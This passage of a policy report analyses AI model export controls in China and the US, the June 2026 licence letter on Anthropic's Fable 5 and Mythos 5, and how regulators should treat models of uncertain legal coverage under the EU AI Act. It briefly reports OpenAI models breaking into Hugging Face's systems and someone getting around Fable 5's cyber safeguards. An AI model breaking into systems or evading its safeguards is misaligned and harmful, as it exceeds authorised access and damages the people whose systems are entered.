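On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. The draft would ban exports of six of these and require licences for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

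One entry covers the core technology of large models, including weights, source code, architecture and important checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). A developer needs a licence to export this technology if the model meets any of three tests. The first two rows of the table use ChinaTalk's count from October.

| Test | Chinese models that meet it |
|---|---|
| At least 10^26 operations | No released model |
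| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| Global top ten in public evaluations | Depends on the ranking |

The parameter test counts total parameters, not just active ones, so Kimi K3 meets it easily with 2.8 trillion. ChinaTalk considers total parameters a much better way than compute to identify the best Chinese models, but notes that a developer could design a model to stay just under the limit.

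A model can also be strong without being large. Z.ai says its GLM-5.4, released in November with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai designed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, which would put it over the limit. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reported that Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion.

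The ranking test is the hardest to apply. It refers to evaluations by "mainstream" Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large industrial platforms, but names none of them. Their rankings may be based on overall performance, specialised abilities, how often customers call the model, safety, training efficiency or something else. ChinaTalk points out that rankings often disagree and that a top-ten place on one narrow measure might be enough. Four organisations ranking models on five measures each would produce 20 top-ten lists, with 200 places in total. Kimi K3 topped a major coding leaderboard in July, according to the National Law Review, so it would probably have met this test then as well as the parameter test.

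The law firm Akin notes in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that the test uses a model's ranking "at the time of export". As with other relative criteria, a model could stop needing a licence once competitors overtook it. A new model has no public ranking, so a developer that posted the weights on the first day could argue that the test did not apply. If the developer first offered the model through a programming interface, rankings would have time to appear before it exported the weights.

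A separate entry would require a licence for models trained on China's "important data", which the cyberspace regulator defines broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe an exception for models that meet several other conditions and whose training data contains no more than 0.1 percent important data. If the ministry counts in tokens, the limit for Kimi K2, which was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, would be 15.5 billion. Even a small model could exceed the 0.1 percent limit, and outsiders have no practical way to check how much important data a model was trained on.

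### What counts as an export

People abroad can use a model that stays in China. According to Ministry of Commerce answers reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), what matters is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. The table applies those answers to Model Z, the Shenzhen laboratory's hypothetical model, which meets the first test with 3 × 10^26 operations. In this example, the laboratory has not yet released the weights.

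| What the laboratory does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use Model Z on servers in China | Not an export |
| Runs Model Z on its own cloud servers in Singapore | Export, possibly with an automatic licence |
| Delivers the weights to a customer in Brazil | Export, needing an ordinary licence |
| Posts the weights publicly for the first time | Export, with an automatic licence proposed |
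| Puts a "lightweight" version on foreign customers' phones | Not an export |

Automatic licensing should let an export go ahead almost as soon as the developer applies. But National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that the ministries have yet to define who qualifies and how, and that "lightweight" has no definition either. Model Z compressed to a tenth of its size might still be too large for an ordinary phone and more capable than most other models.

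The draft excludes technology that is already public. This exclusion covers Kimi K3's published weights but not the unpublished code and data behind them. It does not cover a model's first release, because the technology is not yet public. ChinaTalk suggests that this gives developers a reason to publish large models before the catalogue becomes final.

The draft is less clear about training on foreign servers. If a Chinese company trains a model in Indonesia, the finished weights are created outside China, so they are never exported from it. But to start the training, the company has to send its code and model design to Indonesia, and the draft lists both as core technology. The company could argue that it has exported only plans, and that a model cannot meet a test until someone has trained it. This argument is stronger for the compute and ranking tests than for the parameter test, since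 the design already fixes the number of parameters. The proposed automatic licences cover computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, and joint research that uses foreign resources. Renting a foreign company's servers does not clearly fit either description.

A developer could also move the whole company abroad. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. The Ministry of Commerce reviewed the deal, and a security review led by China's economic planning agency then forced the companies to undo it. In ChinaTalk's view, similar deals would need an export licence under the new rules even if the company had moved abroad.

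That is probably right for technology developed before a company moves, but the draft gives less support for controlling what its engineers develop in Singapore afterwards. Ownership can also be hard to classify. The interim registration rule covers a change in the "actual controller" of technology, but the National Law Review's analysis notes that Announcement 48 does not define the term or discuss the contracts through which foreign investors often hold interests in Chinese companies.

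### Registration before the list is final

The ministries closed their consultation on 15 November 2026 but had not adopted the draft by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated 1 December, says the scope is not yet final, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called it a proposal two days later.

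A lighter duty, registration, has applied since the day the ministries published the draft. Exporters of a listed technology must register before any export that transfers ownership abroad, licenses technology in China for use abroad, or gives a foreign party ownership or control of the technology. The Ministry of Commerce can require registration in other situations. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that required registration while the list was still a draft.

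Exporters register by filing a form and do not need approval. On the form, they state who will receive the technology, what the recipient will use it for and how secret the technology is. Exporters must judge for themselves whether the rule applies, although they may consult the ministries, so they have to interpret the ranking test before anyone has settled what it means.

The duty also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. Suppose a laboratory licensed a listed model to a Malaysian bank in September, delivered the weights and promised an update in December. The laboratory would have to register before sending the update, even though it signed the contract before the rule existed.

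This system is hard to apply to weights published online because there is no contract and no single recipient. ChinaTalk thinks the form's question about exports made without a contract may refer to open-source releases. Developers have treated these releases as covered. MiniMax said it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some recent and forthcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. DeepSeek also registered within a week of the announcement.

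The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) described the companies' registration as approval, which overstates what registration involves. Both companies registered even though neither had a model on ChinaTalk's list of those above 2 trillion parameters, and no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations. They may have relied on the ranking test or another AI entry, or registered as a precaution.

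### The letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States had restricted two American models four months earlier, without using a list or a threshold. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" anywhere in the world access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties in the letter but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

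American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it shut both models down for everyone. Anthropic believed the government had acted because someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. It called the response disproportionate and warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases.

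The government used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can send to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cites two legal grounds. The first is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a power to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

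Both grounds depend on a new view of what an export is. Fable 5's weights stayed on Anthropic's computers, and foreign users received only the model's answers. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply. The Commerce Department assumed in its letter that giving access was an export. Under the draft from China's Ministry of Commerce, by contrast, foreign use of a model running in China is not an export.

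On 26 June, Lutnick exempted listed "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the department had withdrawn the controls on both models, and the company began restoring access on 1 July. The public regained access to Fable 5, but in July Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions.

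Lutnick wrote in the letter withdrawing the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of future models (quoted in The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). The licence requirement lasted less than three weeks, but some of these commitments have no obvious end date.

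### American rules that follow technology abroad

American export law can also apply to goods that have never been in the United States. Under a foreign direct product rule, a product made abroad may need an American licence if it was made with specified American technology or in a factory that depends on American equipment. In 2020, the Commerce Department used such a rule to stop foreign factories from making advanced chips for the Chinese company Huawei with American tools.

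The department extended this reasoning to AI models in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. A foreign direct product rule applied the same control to weights trained abroad in data centres built around American chips. In effect, the department treated weights as the product of a data centre, like goods made in a factory.

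The comparison is partly sound, since nobody could have produced those weights without a lot of computing. But a model also depends on its developers' data and methods, while the chips only perform arithmetic. The same argument could extend American control to a film or a drug design produced on Nvidia chips. The department avoided that result by limiting the rule to the weights of the largest closed models.

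The rule would have covered Model Z if the Shenzhen laboratory had trained it in Malaysia on American chips and kept its weights private, but not if the laboratory had released the weights publicly. The rule would not have covered Kimi K3, because Moonshot published its weights and apparently trained it with less than 10^26 operations. For a secretive developer, a regulator would have had to establish both the amount of compute and the origin of the chips.

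The presumption against extraterritoriality would probably not have helped the laboratory much, because Congress wrote the export statute to cover re-exports by foreign persons. No court decided the separate question of whether weights count as the product of a chip. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The text was still in the federal regulations in July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The department planned to remove it in a replacement rule.

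Export rules can also control a model through commitments from the buyers of chips. When the department began reviewing exports of H200-class chips to China case by case in January 2026, its conditions included a commitment from cloud companies not to transfer the weights of models trained on those chips. This avoids the argument about whose product the weights are, but the commitment is useful only if someone can check that the companies are keeping it.

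A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 controls the use of chips before a model exists. It requires licences for arrangements that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres outside the United States. The threshold is roughly equivalent to 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Companies already providing such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain licences.

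The number of chips a company has limits how fast it can train, but not the total compute it can use. At 40 percent of their peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second each, 750 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. They could repeat Kimi K2's pre-training run of 3 × 10^24 operations in about four months. A run of 10^25 operations would take 13 months, and one of 10^26 would take nearly 11 years. A Chinese company could still train a useful model below the threshold, but it would struggle to keep up with larger competitors.

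Counting rented chips is easier than estimating the compute used to train a finished model, but a company that rents 500 chips from each of two operators could dispute whether the threshold applies to each contract or to the total. A Chinese-founded company based in Singapore could also dispute whether it counts as Chinese.

Moonshot is particularly exposed because it rents computing power to train its models and prefers foreign suppliers, according to The Business Times' sources. They said the company expected the gap between its major models to grow from the usual six months to a year or longer if it lost all foreign computing. It has looked for more capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors. If it trains abroad, it may face American controls on the chips and Chinese controls on the code it sends there.

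### Speed, notice and openness to challenge

The Commerce Department's letter, China's registration duty and the 2025 weights threshold all restricted exports of advanced models, but developers got much more warning of some than of others.

| Measure | Speed | Notice | Openness to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 letter | Immediate | Private letter to one company | Negotiation, or a suit over the department's powers |
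| China's interim registration | Immediate | Public announcement, with no advance warning | Questions to the ministries; comments on the draft list |
| January 2025 weights threshold | Months before most duties applied | Public figure that a developer could calculate before training | Public criticism, or a suit over the department's powers |

The letter was the quickest way to stop access to particular models, partly because the department did not consult other agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that interagency review was not required, according to S&P Global (2026). To use a threshold instead, the department would have had to find a figure that covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but not models it did not want to restrict.

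Both American measures are hard to challenge in court. Congress exempted decisions under the export statute from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Anthropic could still have argued that the department exceeded its powers by treating access to a model as an export. Since the department withdrew the controls after 18 days, negotiation was probably faster than a lawsuit. A company with less contact with the government might not have been able to negotiate.

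Publishing a threshold lets other companies, foreign governments and members of Congress object to it before it applies to anyone. The registration duty is also public, but the ministries consulted only on the list. Chinese courts do not hear direct challenges to rules of general application, so a developer would usually have to wait for a decision against it, such as a penalty for failing to register, before going to court.

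Anthropic knew which models the letter covered, but its competitors had to rely on news reports. Even after Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, they could not tell from it which abilities or weaknesses in their own models might lead to another letter.

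## Should an uncertain case count as inside or outside?

A regulator that can't tell whether a law covers a model still has to treat the model as covered or not covered until someone finds out. Brundage and colleagues note that people differ in whether they would rather tolerate unnecessary burdens or missed dangers. The choice is easier to discuss with an estimate of how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

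### Weighing the two mistakes

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, asks how strong evidence should have to be before a tribunal acts on it, and compares the tribunal to a doctor deciding whether to operate. A sensible doctor weighs the chance of disease together with how much surgery would help a sick patient and how much it would hurt a healthy one, rather than operating whenever the chance of disease is above 50 percent. Kaplow argues that a tribunal deciding whether to permit future conduct, for example by licensing a nuclear plant, should reason in much the same way.

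Deciding whether to apply a legal duty to a model is a similar problem. Let p be the chance that the model truly belongs inside the law, H the net benefit of applying the duty to a model that belongs, and C the cost of applying it to one that does not. Presuming that the model is inside gains H with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it is the better choice when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

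This rearranges to:

p > C ÷ (C + H)

The right-hand side is the cut-off. For Model X, the invented model from earlier sections, an outsider put the chance of exceeding 10^26 operations at about 22 percent. Suppose the developer must send the government a contact and a compute estimate, and that this filing duty costs $50,000 when it is unnecessary and is worth $1 million when it is needed. The cut-off is then just under 5 percent. Because 22 percent is above that, the regulator should presume that Model X is inside. On average, the regulator gains 0.22 × $1 million − 0.78 × $50,000, or $181,000, by doing so.

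Now suppose that full safety duties, including tests and an outside audit, have a C of $5 million and an H of $10 million. The cut-off is 33 percent, and applying these duties to Model X would lose $1.7 million on average, so the regulator should presume the model is outside.

The same uncertain model can therefore be inside for one duty and outside for another. In American civil courts, a claim ordinarily succeeds if it is more likely than not to be true. That standard would put Model X outside for both duties. Kaplow points out that it leaves out the size of the gains and losses. The standard matches the formula only when C and H are equal.

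A presumption of coverage also lowers the threshold in practice. The next table gives the smallest compute estimate at which a model would be covered under the 10^26 threshold, using the same log-normal calculation as before.

| Duty | Cut-off | Smallest estimate inside, if accurate to a factor of 2 | Smallest estimate inside, if accurate to a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | 5% | 5.0 × 10^25 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
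| Full safety duties, H of $10 million | 33% | 8.3 × 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| Full safety duties, H of $1 billion | 0.5% | 3.4 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^24 |

When information is poor, the filing duty would apply to models even if the best estimate of their compute is less than a tenth of the threshold. Their developers could avoid the duty by supplying better figures.

The formula treats the models as given, but Kaplow warns that the calculation is different when a rule affects what people do beforehand. A developer might end a training run early to stay clear of the doubtful range, and C does not include the loss of the better model it would have built. It is hard to imagine a developer stopping early to avoid a $50,000 filing, but plausible if the duties would cost $5 million.

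The formula also ignores any benefit from applying a duty to a model outside the law. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is probably about as dangerous as one trained with 1.01 × 10^26, so testing it is still useful. The cut-off should therefore be slightly lower for close calls about compute, but not when the doubt is about whether a model is only a narrow tool, such as a speech transcriber.

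### When the benefit is very large or unknown

H is the hardest figure to estimate because it depends on changes in risk that are too small for anyone to measure. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a safety duty that lowered its probability by one in 100,000 would be worth $10 million, and the cut-off would be 33 percent. A duty that lowered it by one in 1,000 would be worth $1 billion, and the cut-off would be 0.5 percent.

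The regulator only needs to judge whether H is above the break-even point. For Model X, that point is about 3.5 times C, which is $177,000 for the filing duty and nearly $18 million for full safety duties. The filing decision is fairly secure because it would be the same if H were $180,000 instead of the assumed $1 million. The decision on safety duties is fragile because doubling H would reverse it.

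If the regulator thinks several values of H are possible, it should use their probability-weighted average rather than the most likely one. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that safety duties are worth $5 million and a 10 percent chance that they are worth $500 million. The most likely value gives a cut-off of 50 percent, which would leave Model X outside. The weighted average is $54.5 million, which gives a cut-off of 8 percent and would bring Model X inside.

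This makes the result depend on the least certain part of the estimate. If H were $1 trillion, the cut-off for safety duties would be one in 200,000, and almost any large model with an undisclosed compute total would count as inside, so the formula would no longer help to choose between models. A regulator that believed such a figure would have to think the threshold itself far too high, and it should openly ask the legislature to lower it.

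High stakes alone don't decide the question either. As Kaplow observes, multiplying the consequences on both sides by the same number doesn't change the balance between them. C could be enormous too, for example if the duties delayed a model that would have sped up medical research.

### Defaults that draw out information

The developer usually knows more than the regulator. If Model X's weights are public, an outsider lacks only the number of training tokens, and learning that it was 40 trillion would remove most of the doubt. If the regulator presumes that uncertain models are outside the law, the developer has no legal reason to publish that number. A developer that had used 80 trillion tokens would have a good reason to withhold it, because the model's total training compute would be 1.4 × 10^26.

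In 1989, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described a type of rule they called a penalty default. Such a rule sets terms that a party dislikes, so that the party will reveal what it knows to get better ones. Their main example was Hadley v. Baxendale, an 1854 English case. A carrier delivered a mill's crankshaft late, and the miller sued for lost profits. The court denied the claim because the carrier had not known how much depended on the delivery. After that decision, a customer with unusually large potential losses had a reason to tell the carrier.

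Karkkainen's *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (2006) applies the idea to regulation. The clearest example is California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986. Businesses must warn anyone they expose to listed toxic chemicals unless they can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $2,500 a day. A court held that dentists had to prove that the mercury in fillings posed no significant risk, even though the people suing them had offered no evidence of harm.

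A business could avoid the uncertainty by staying below a numerical limit for a chemical, if the state had set one. Companies therefore helped the state set limits, though they would normally have had reason to withhold their data, and California adopted nearly 300. According to Karkkainen, this was much faster and cheaper than conventional regulation. One of the measure's drafters credits it with an 85 percent fall in California's air emissions of carcinogens between 1988 and 1997, compared with 50 percent nationally, though other rules probably contributed. Critics consider the measure too harsh, and attempts to copy it in five other states failed.

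A harsh default is not enough if developers expect nobody to enforce it. American law bans harming the habitat of endangered species, but since 1982 landowners have been able to get a permit to do so if they produce a conservation plan. For years few applied, partly because work done quietly was unlikely to be noticed. Applications rose in the 1990s when the government threatened to enforce the ban across southern California to protect a songbird. Some landowners thought the negotiations looked like extortion, and Karkkainen accepts that there is a fine line between negotiation and extortion.

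A penalty default for AI could apply full safety duties to any uncertain model whose developer refused to give its parameter and token counts. The error-cost calculation put Model X outside those duties, but a developer's refusal could change p, the probability that the model is above the threshold. Suppose there are 100 models like Model X, of which 22 are above the threshold. If 90 percent of the developers below it disclose their figures and 30 percent of those above it do, about 23 models remain undisclosed, and about 15 of them are above the threshold. The probability that an undisclosed model is above the threshold is then 66 percent, which exceeds the 33 percent cut-off.

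This works only if honest developers know about the rule and can disclose at little expense. A developer may also stay silent because it has never heard of the law, finds answering too expensive or wants to protect a trade secret. If developers on both sides of the threshold disclose at the same rate, p stays at 22 percent and the regulator learns nothing from silence.

### A developer abroad that never answers

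The miller in Hadley needed the carrier, and businesses in California needed to operate there, but a foreign laboratory that gives away its weights may need nothing from the regulator. Suppose Model X's developer is such a laboratory, has no local property or customers, and ignores every letter from the regulator. It would probably have ignored them whatever its compute total, so its silence is weak evidence about that total, and a presumption that the model is inside does it no harm.

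The regulator could press the laboratory to file by forbidding local companies to host Model X until it does. If 200 companies each spent $40,000 moving to another model, C would rise from $50,000 to $8 million. Even if H stayed at $1 million, the cut-off would be 89 percent, far above Model X's 22 percent. H would probably fall too, because the regulator would receive no filing and people who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

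A ban might still be worthwhile if the model were dangerous, but the regulator would need evidence of danger, which a missing filing does not provide. The regulator can get some evidence without the developer's help, as the US testing body CAISI did with GLM-5.2. In the EU, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if its requests for information yield too little, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Such tests help most under a law that also has a capability criterion.

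The fairest approach is probably to record that this laboratory owes a filing and leave its local users alone. This rewards it for not answering, since competitors that answer have to pay for their filings. The regulator could reduce that advantage by publishing a list of developers that haven't answered, which hospitals and banks might check when choosing a model.

### The case for presuming outside

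People should be able to find out what the law requires before they act, especially if they could be penalized. A developer that trained a model believing it was exempt could fairly object if a regulator later presumed otherwise and fined it for the months in between. Supporters of presuming inside can answer that a published presumption also gives warning. A rule that every model with a public compute estimate above 5 × 10^25 must file is as clear as a rule that says 10^26. The presumption should apply only from the date the regulator notifies the developer, so that nobody is fined for an earlier honest mistake. This answer is good when the doubt is about a number, but much weaker when it is about a phrase such as "significant generality", because the developer has no figure to check.

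Small developers also object that paperwork costs them proportionally more. Whether this matters depends on the threshold. A developer that might have exceeded 10^26 operations could easily afford a $50,000 filing, since a run of that size cost more than $100 million in 2024. At the same price per operation, a run of 10^23 operations, the EU's lower threshold, would have cost around $100,000, so the filing would cost half as much as the training. Exempting small firms is one solution to the paperwork problem. Proposition 65, for example, exempts businesses with fewer than ten employees.

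Presuming that the law covers foreign developers can also provoke their governments. If Europe presumes that its law covers an American or Chinese laboratory, the United States and China can do the same to European companies. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) suggested that the new enforcement powers could worsen an already tense relationship between the Commission and the large American developers. A foreign developer may also need its own government's permission to rebut the presumption. If China adopts its draft export catalogue, a developer there might need a licence to send abroad the technical documents that would show the law does not cover it.

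Treating domestic and foreign developers alike would remove the most obvious reason for retaliation, and asking only for a compute estimate would avoid most conflicts with export rules. Neither step would help much if another government objected to all foreign supervision of its companies. For expensive duties, the possible retaliation should be counted in C, which raises the cut-off.

### The case for presuming inside

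Bommasani and colleagues warned California's government that some harms from AI may be permanent, though they added that experts disagree about how likely these are. A regulator can later lift a duty that turns out to be unnecessary, but nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. This is a strong argument for duties that apply before release, such as testing. The argument is weak for a duty to file a report afterwards, which prevents no harm directly, or for a model whose weights are already public. Excessive caution can also do permanent damage, for example if a start-up runs out of money while it waits for a decision.

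Regulators also tend to find out late. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos and still had no access to the model. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog. Even developers can be surprised by what their models can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, while versions trained with more than about 2 × 10^22 operations suddenly could. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for partly correct answers.

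Those who would presume that an uncertain case falls outside the law can reply that the remedy for late discovery is a power to ask questions, which the Commission now has. But a regulator has to know that a model exists before it can ask about it, and a company that believes it is exempt may refuse to answer. A legislature could address such refusals by requiring any AI developer to answer questions about whether the law covers it, though that duty would itself be a small presumption of coverage.

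Presuming that uncertain cases fall outside the law can also reward ignorance. *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004) found this in American environmental law, which did not require companies to study the harm they might cause and imposed more regulation on those that did. An AI developer is in a similar position if measuring its compute carefully can only bring it new duties. The usual objection to presuming that uncertain cases fall inside is that a harsh presumption might make developers hide more or leave the market. Requiring only a simple filing avoids most of that risk, because complying would be easier than hiding.

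*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) argues that regulators should treat large models as breaking the law until developers prove otherwise. It says regulators already treat aircraft and medicines this way, and it puts the burden on developers because civil society lacks the money and data to prove a violation. This is a good reason to make the better-informed side produce the evidence. But the proposal concerns whether models comply with privacy and discrimination law, not whether those laws cover them. An aircraft manufacturer knows that aviation law applies to it before it has to prove that a design is safe. Putting the burden of proof on a developer is harsher when the law may not apply to it.

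On balance, the arguments for presuming that an uncertain case is inside are convincing for inexpensive duties to provide information, and most of the objections concern details that a legislature could fix. The objections are stronger for expensive duties, and a regulator should want either a higher p or some direct sign that the model is dangerous before imposing them.

### Designs between the two defaults

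A law can also use something between full coverage and none. The table compares five designs and shows how each would apply to the silent foreign laboratory.

| Design | What the developer of an uncertain model does | Effect if a foreign developer never answers |
|---|---|---|
| Notification only | Files a contact and a compute estimate | The regulator has a record of the missing filing |
| Provisional status | Carries out the duties until a deadline | Little, unless it has local property or customers |
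| Advance ruling | Asks the regulator before training or release | None |
| Safe harbour | Keeps a documented estimate made in good faith | None |
| Duty on hosts | Nothing | Local companies report or remove the model |

The error-cost calculation most directly supports requiring notification alone, because C is so small. A developer might still hesitate to file if the regulator could later use the form as an admission that the law applied, so the law should say that filing is not an admission. Notification also has no benefit unless the regulator reads the filings.

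Provisional status applies the full duties for a limited time, such as 90 days. A shorter period doesn't necessarily change the result. If 90 days of duties carry a quarter of the cost and a quarter of the benefit, the cut-off is still 33 percent. Provisional status works when the benefit comes early. Suppose most of the danger arises just after release, before outsiders have tested the model, so the first 90 days bring $8 million of the $10 million benefit for $1.25 million of the cost. The cut-off then falls to 14 percent, and Model X counts as inside for that period. If the developer has to pay for most of the work at the start, the cut-off rises instead.

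If the duties lapse when the time runs out, the regulator has a reason to decide quickly. If they become permanent, the developer has a reason to produce evidence, but an understaffed regulator can keep them in place by doing nothing. Karkkainen describes a federal waste law in which Congress used a deadline to put pressure on the Environmental Protection Agency. Drastic restrictions on landfills would take effect unless the agency wrote alternative rules by a certain date. China's interim registration rule has no fixed end.

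A developer seeking an advance ruling describes a planned model, and the regulator says whether the law would cover it. Tax authorities issue such rulings for complicated transactions. They suit compute thresholds because developers plan their training runs. A ruling on one coding model could also guide the developers of others if the regulator published it without the trade secrets. The ruling should bind the regulator only if the developer's description was accurate. Advance rulings help companies that want to comply, but companies with something to hide won't request them.

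A safe harbour protects a developer from penalties if it made a reasonable estimate that turned out to be wrong. The final version of California's vetoed SB 1047 came close to this. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* reproduces the bill's definition, which measured the cost of training "as reasonably assessed by the developer". That phrase applied only to the $100 million cost condition, but the same approach could also work for the compute figure.

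A safe harbour could lead developers to choose the lowest estimate they can defend. If it allowed errors of 30 percent, a developer that had used 1.4 × 10^26 operations could report 9.9 × 10^25 and stay just inside the margin. Requiring developers to commit to an estimation method before training would make this harder. The protection should also end once the developer learns the true figure, so that it excuses the past mistake but not continued failure to comply. Limiting the safe harbour to developers that had filed their estimates would give them another reason to disclose.

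Of the designs in the table, only duties on other companies reach the silent laboratory's model. President Biden's revoked executive order used a version of this design for training. Ansari notes that it required reports from companies hosting computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second and with very fast internal networks. A cluster at that threshold would have roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a month at 40 percent utilisation. The hosting company knows how many chips it has, so it can comply without the developer's help. A developer could try to avoid the rule by dividing its training among smaller clusters.

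A company that only hosts a finished model knows much less. It can report how many customers use the model, pass on safety warnings and remove the model if the regulator orders it. It doesn't know how much compute a laboratory in another country used, so requiring it to guarantee the developer's compliance would mostly lead it to drop foreign models. The same would apply to an importer that builds the model into a product. Duties on hosts and importers wouldn't affect someone who downloads the weights at home.

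### Factual, textual and territorial doubt

Penalty defaults are best suited to cases where the developer holds the missing fact, because the developer can resolve the doubt by revealing it. That justification does not apply when someone else holds the fact, as when a company fine-tunes a model whose original compute is secret.

When the text is unclear, the legislature or the regulator can resolve the doubt more easily than the developer, which has no hidden answer to disclose. Presuming that an uncertain case is outside the law gives them a reason to do so. Courts often treat contracts similarly, reading an unclear clause against the party that wrote it. The error-cost formula still applies, with p as the chance that a court would choose the broader reading, so a light filing duty might be justified even here. But a developer that adopted a reasonable reading should not face a penalty if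 a court later rejects it. Because one decision can settle the meaning for many models, advance rulings and early test cases are more useful for textual doubt than for factual doubt.

Territorial doubt often involves both missing facts and unclear law, as with the Buffalo download, and the operator of a download site may know more than the developer about who downloaded a model. A wrong presumption also risks retaliation, so C is higher than in a purely domestic case. A sensible compromise is to presume that the developer is outside the law until the regulator can show that it deliberately did something in the territory, such as selling subscriptions there. After that, the regulator would presume that the developer is inside for duties that cost little to comply with. The developer can control which presumption applies by refusing local customers.

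A single model can raise all three kinds of doubt, and if the probabilities are independent, they multiply. Suppose Model X's developer is abroad and there is a 50 percent chance that a court would find a sufficient territorial link. The chance that the model belongs inside falls from 22 to 11 percent, which is still high enough to justify the $50,000 filing duty. If there is also only a 40 percent chance that the model meets an unclear definition, the combined chance is 4.4 percent. That is slightly below the cut-off, so the regulator should not presume that even the filing duty applies.

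## Presumption and rebuttal in EU law

Of the EU's two compute figures, only the higher one, 10^25 FLOP, creates a presumption that the developer has to rebut.

### The indicator at 10^23 FLOP

The European Commission chose 10^23 FLOP as the indicator in its guidelines because a recital of the Act treats models with at least a billion parameters as general-purpose, and developers typically use about 10^23 FLOP to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission first proposed a lower figure because several of its example models had used less than 10^23 FLOP. It dropped those examples after deciding that academic groups and research non-profits had trained them only for research, so they did not represent the models the Act is meant to cover.

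The indicator also depends on the type of output, because a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. A model trained only to play chess does not meet the indicator, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. The speech transcriber mentioned earlier does meet it, because a transcript is text, and falls outside the rules only through an exception for narrow models.

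The guidelines limit the Commission, though they don't bind developers or courts. In Dansk Rørindustri (2005), a case about fines for a cartel of pipe manufacturers, the EU's Court of Justice held that once the Commission has published rules for its own conduct, it needs a good reason to depart from them in a particular case. If the Commission fined the developer of a speech transcriber, the developer could demand that the Commission explain why the model differed from the published example.

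Because 10^23 is only an indicator, a developer whose model exceeds it has no presumption to rebut. If the developer of the coding model from the start of this report went to court, the Commission would probably have to show that the model displays "significant generality", with the compute figure as one piece of evidence.

The presumption at 10^25 FLOP applies only to general-purpose models, so a model that only forecasts the weather is outside both tiers even if its training took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer of a large but narrow model should first argue that it is not general-purpose, because the developer does not bear the burden of proof on that point.

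### Contesting the presumption at 10^25 FLOP

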